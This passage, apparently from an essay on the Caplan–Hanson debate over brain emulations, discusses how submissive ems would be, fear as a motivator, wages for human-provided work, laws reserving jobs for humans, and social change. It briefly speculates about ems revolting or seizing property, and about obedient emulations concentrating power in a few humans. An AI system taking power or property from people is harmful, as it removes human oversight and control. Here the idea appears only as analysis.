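Caplan doesn't expect an em revolt. He thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Such ems would pose no serious threat, and humans would stay in charge of business and politics.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further in a review quoted in *Alexander on Age of Em*, predicting that firms would remove ems' sex drive and use stimulants until the ems wanted to think only about their task.

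Hanson accepts that ems would be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people are today. He notes that employed men in the US, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week from 1820 to 1850 and were still recognisably human. But he finds extreme submission implausible because it would make workers less useful. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who attend to relationships and office politics often do better than those who only complete tasks.

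Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whether fear would be a good way to motivate ems. Caplan thinks owners would threaten ems with pain or death, and points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked quickly and well while fearing execution. Hanson replies that threats help mainly with routine physical work, and that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan responds that those people are free to quit. One successful project is weak evidence that terror works in general, but Caplan is right that we can learn little about workers who can't leave by studying free workers.

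How obedient firms would want ems to be probably varies by job. A firm that wanted invoices checked would choose the most obedient copy available, while a firm that wanted new medicines might accept a difficult one. In either case, competition would let firms do little out of kindness. If wages barely covered running costs, an em that took 10% more time off could survive only if the extra rest made it at least that much more productive.

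Even if humans stayed in charge, as Caplan concludes, control might rest with a small group, because docile workers obey their owners. Today's governments need millions of soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, which gives ordinary people some power. A ruler with enough obedient emulations and robots would need far fewer of them. So docility would reduce the risk of emulations seizing people's property, but it could make it easier for some humans to do so.

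### Work that people want from people

The $5,000 wage in the income table assumes that nobody cares whether a human does the work. If people spent 5% of the larger economy's output on care, teaching, performances and other services from humans, those services would bring in $40,000 per person. That is close to the $48,000 per person earned from work at the start of the example, if labour received 60% of income. If output had only doubled, the same 5% would bring in $8,000. Preferences for human work therefore protect wages best if artificial brains make customers much richer.

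Even the $40,000 is probably too high, because emulations would have little use for human nurses. If humans received only half of the output and spent 5% of that on one another's services, the figure would be $20,000. That is also an average, and a few stars may receive most of the money spent on performers. Care work is more likely to provide income for many people, because one person can comfort only a few others at a time. Health care and social assistance employ about one in seven American workers, although they spend much of their time on records, tests and other tasks that patients might happily leave to a machine.

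Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might find work even if machines did everything better, because a machine's time might be too valuable to spend on tasks that people can do. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an artificial brain with a robot body can care for ten patients in the time a person needs for one. If an hour of the machine's time is worth $500 elsewhere, a person can charge up to $50 an hour for the same care. If firms can easily make more machines and an hour of machine time costs $5, the person can charge only 50 cents. Human work would still be worth something, but the pay might not cover food and rent.

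Laws could create demand for human work, and some already do on a small scale. Tennessee now prohibits companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone, and would require a human to corroborate any such decision that relied mainly on software (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). This might protect workers from bad decisions, but it would create few jobs, because one manager could corroborate many decisions a day.

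Politics is probably where people would insist most strongly on humans. The sponsors of Tennessee's personhood law cited chatbots on ballots and robot chief executives as reasons for it, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Ohio's bill would bar AI from serving as a company director or manager. But the US has only about half a million elected posts, many of them part-time. A law can also reserve a job for a human without ensuring the human makes the decisions. A director who always followed an artificial brain's advice would comply with Ohio's bill.

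### Large social change with ordinary growth

Even if Caplan is right that growth would stay modest, artificial brains could change society a great deal. Suppose output keeps growing at 2% a year for 20 years, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 30%. Output would be 49% higher, but total wages would be 26% lower. Growth would look normal in the national accounts, but most people who lived on wages would be poorer.

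A few emulations could cause legal upheaval without visibly affecting economic output. If a dead founder's emulation could keep voting the founder's shares, control of some of the largest companies might never pass to anyone else. Courts would have to decide whether a widow was still married if her husband had been emulated, and whether a murderer's emulation should go to prison. Today's chips could run about two thousand emulations, which would be enough to raise all these questions.

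Family life and politics might also change if people no longer had to work. Caplan complained that Hanson says almost nothing about this, even though his scenario makes humans rich and idle almost overnight. Caplan asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, how they would compete for status, and what would happen to party politics and religion. Hanson had replied that very little happens to humans during the em era, which may be true if it lasts only a year or two. If artificial brains spread over several decades, people would have time to change how they live, even if economic growth stayed ordinary.
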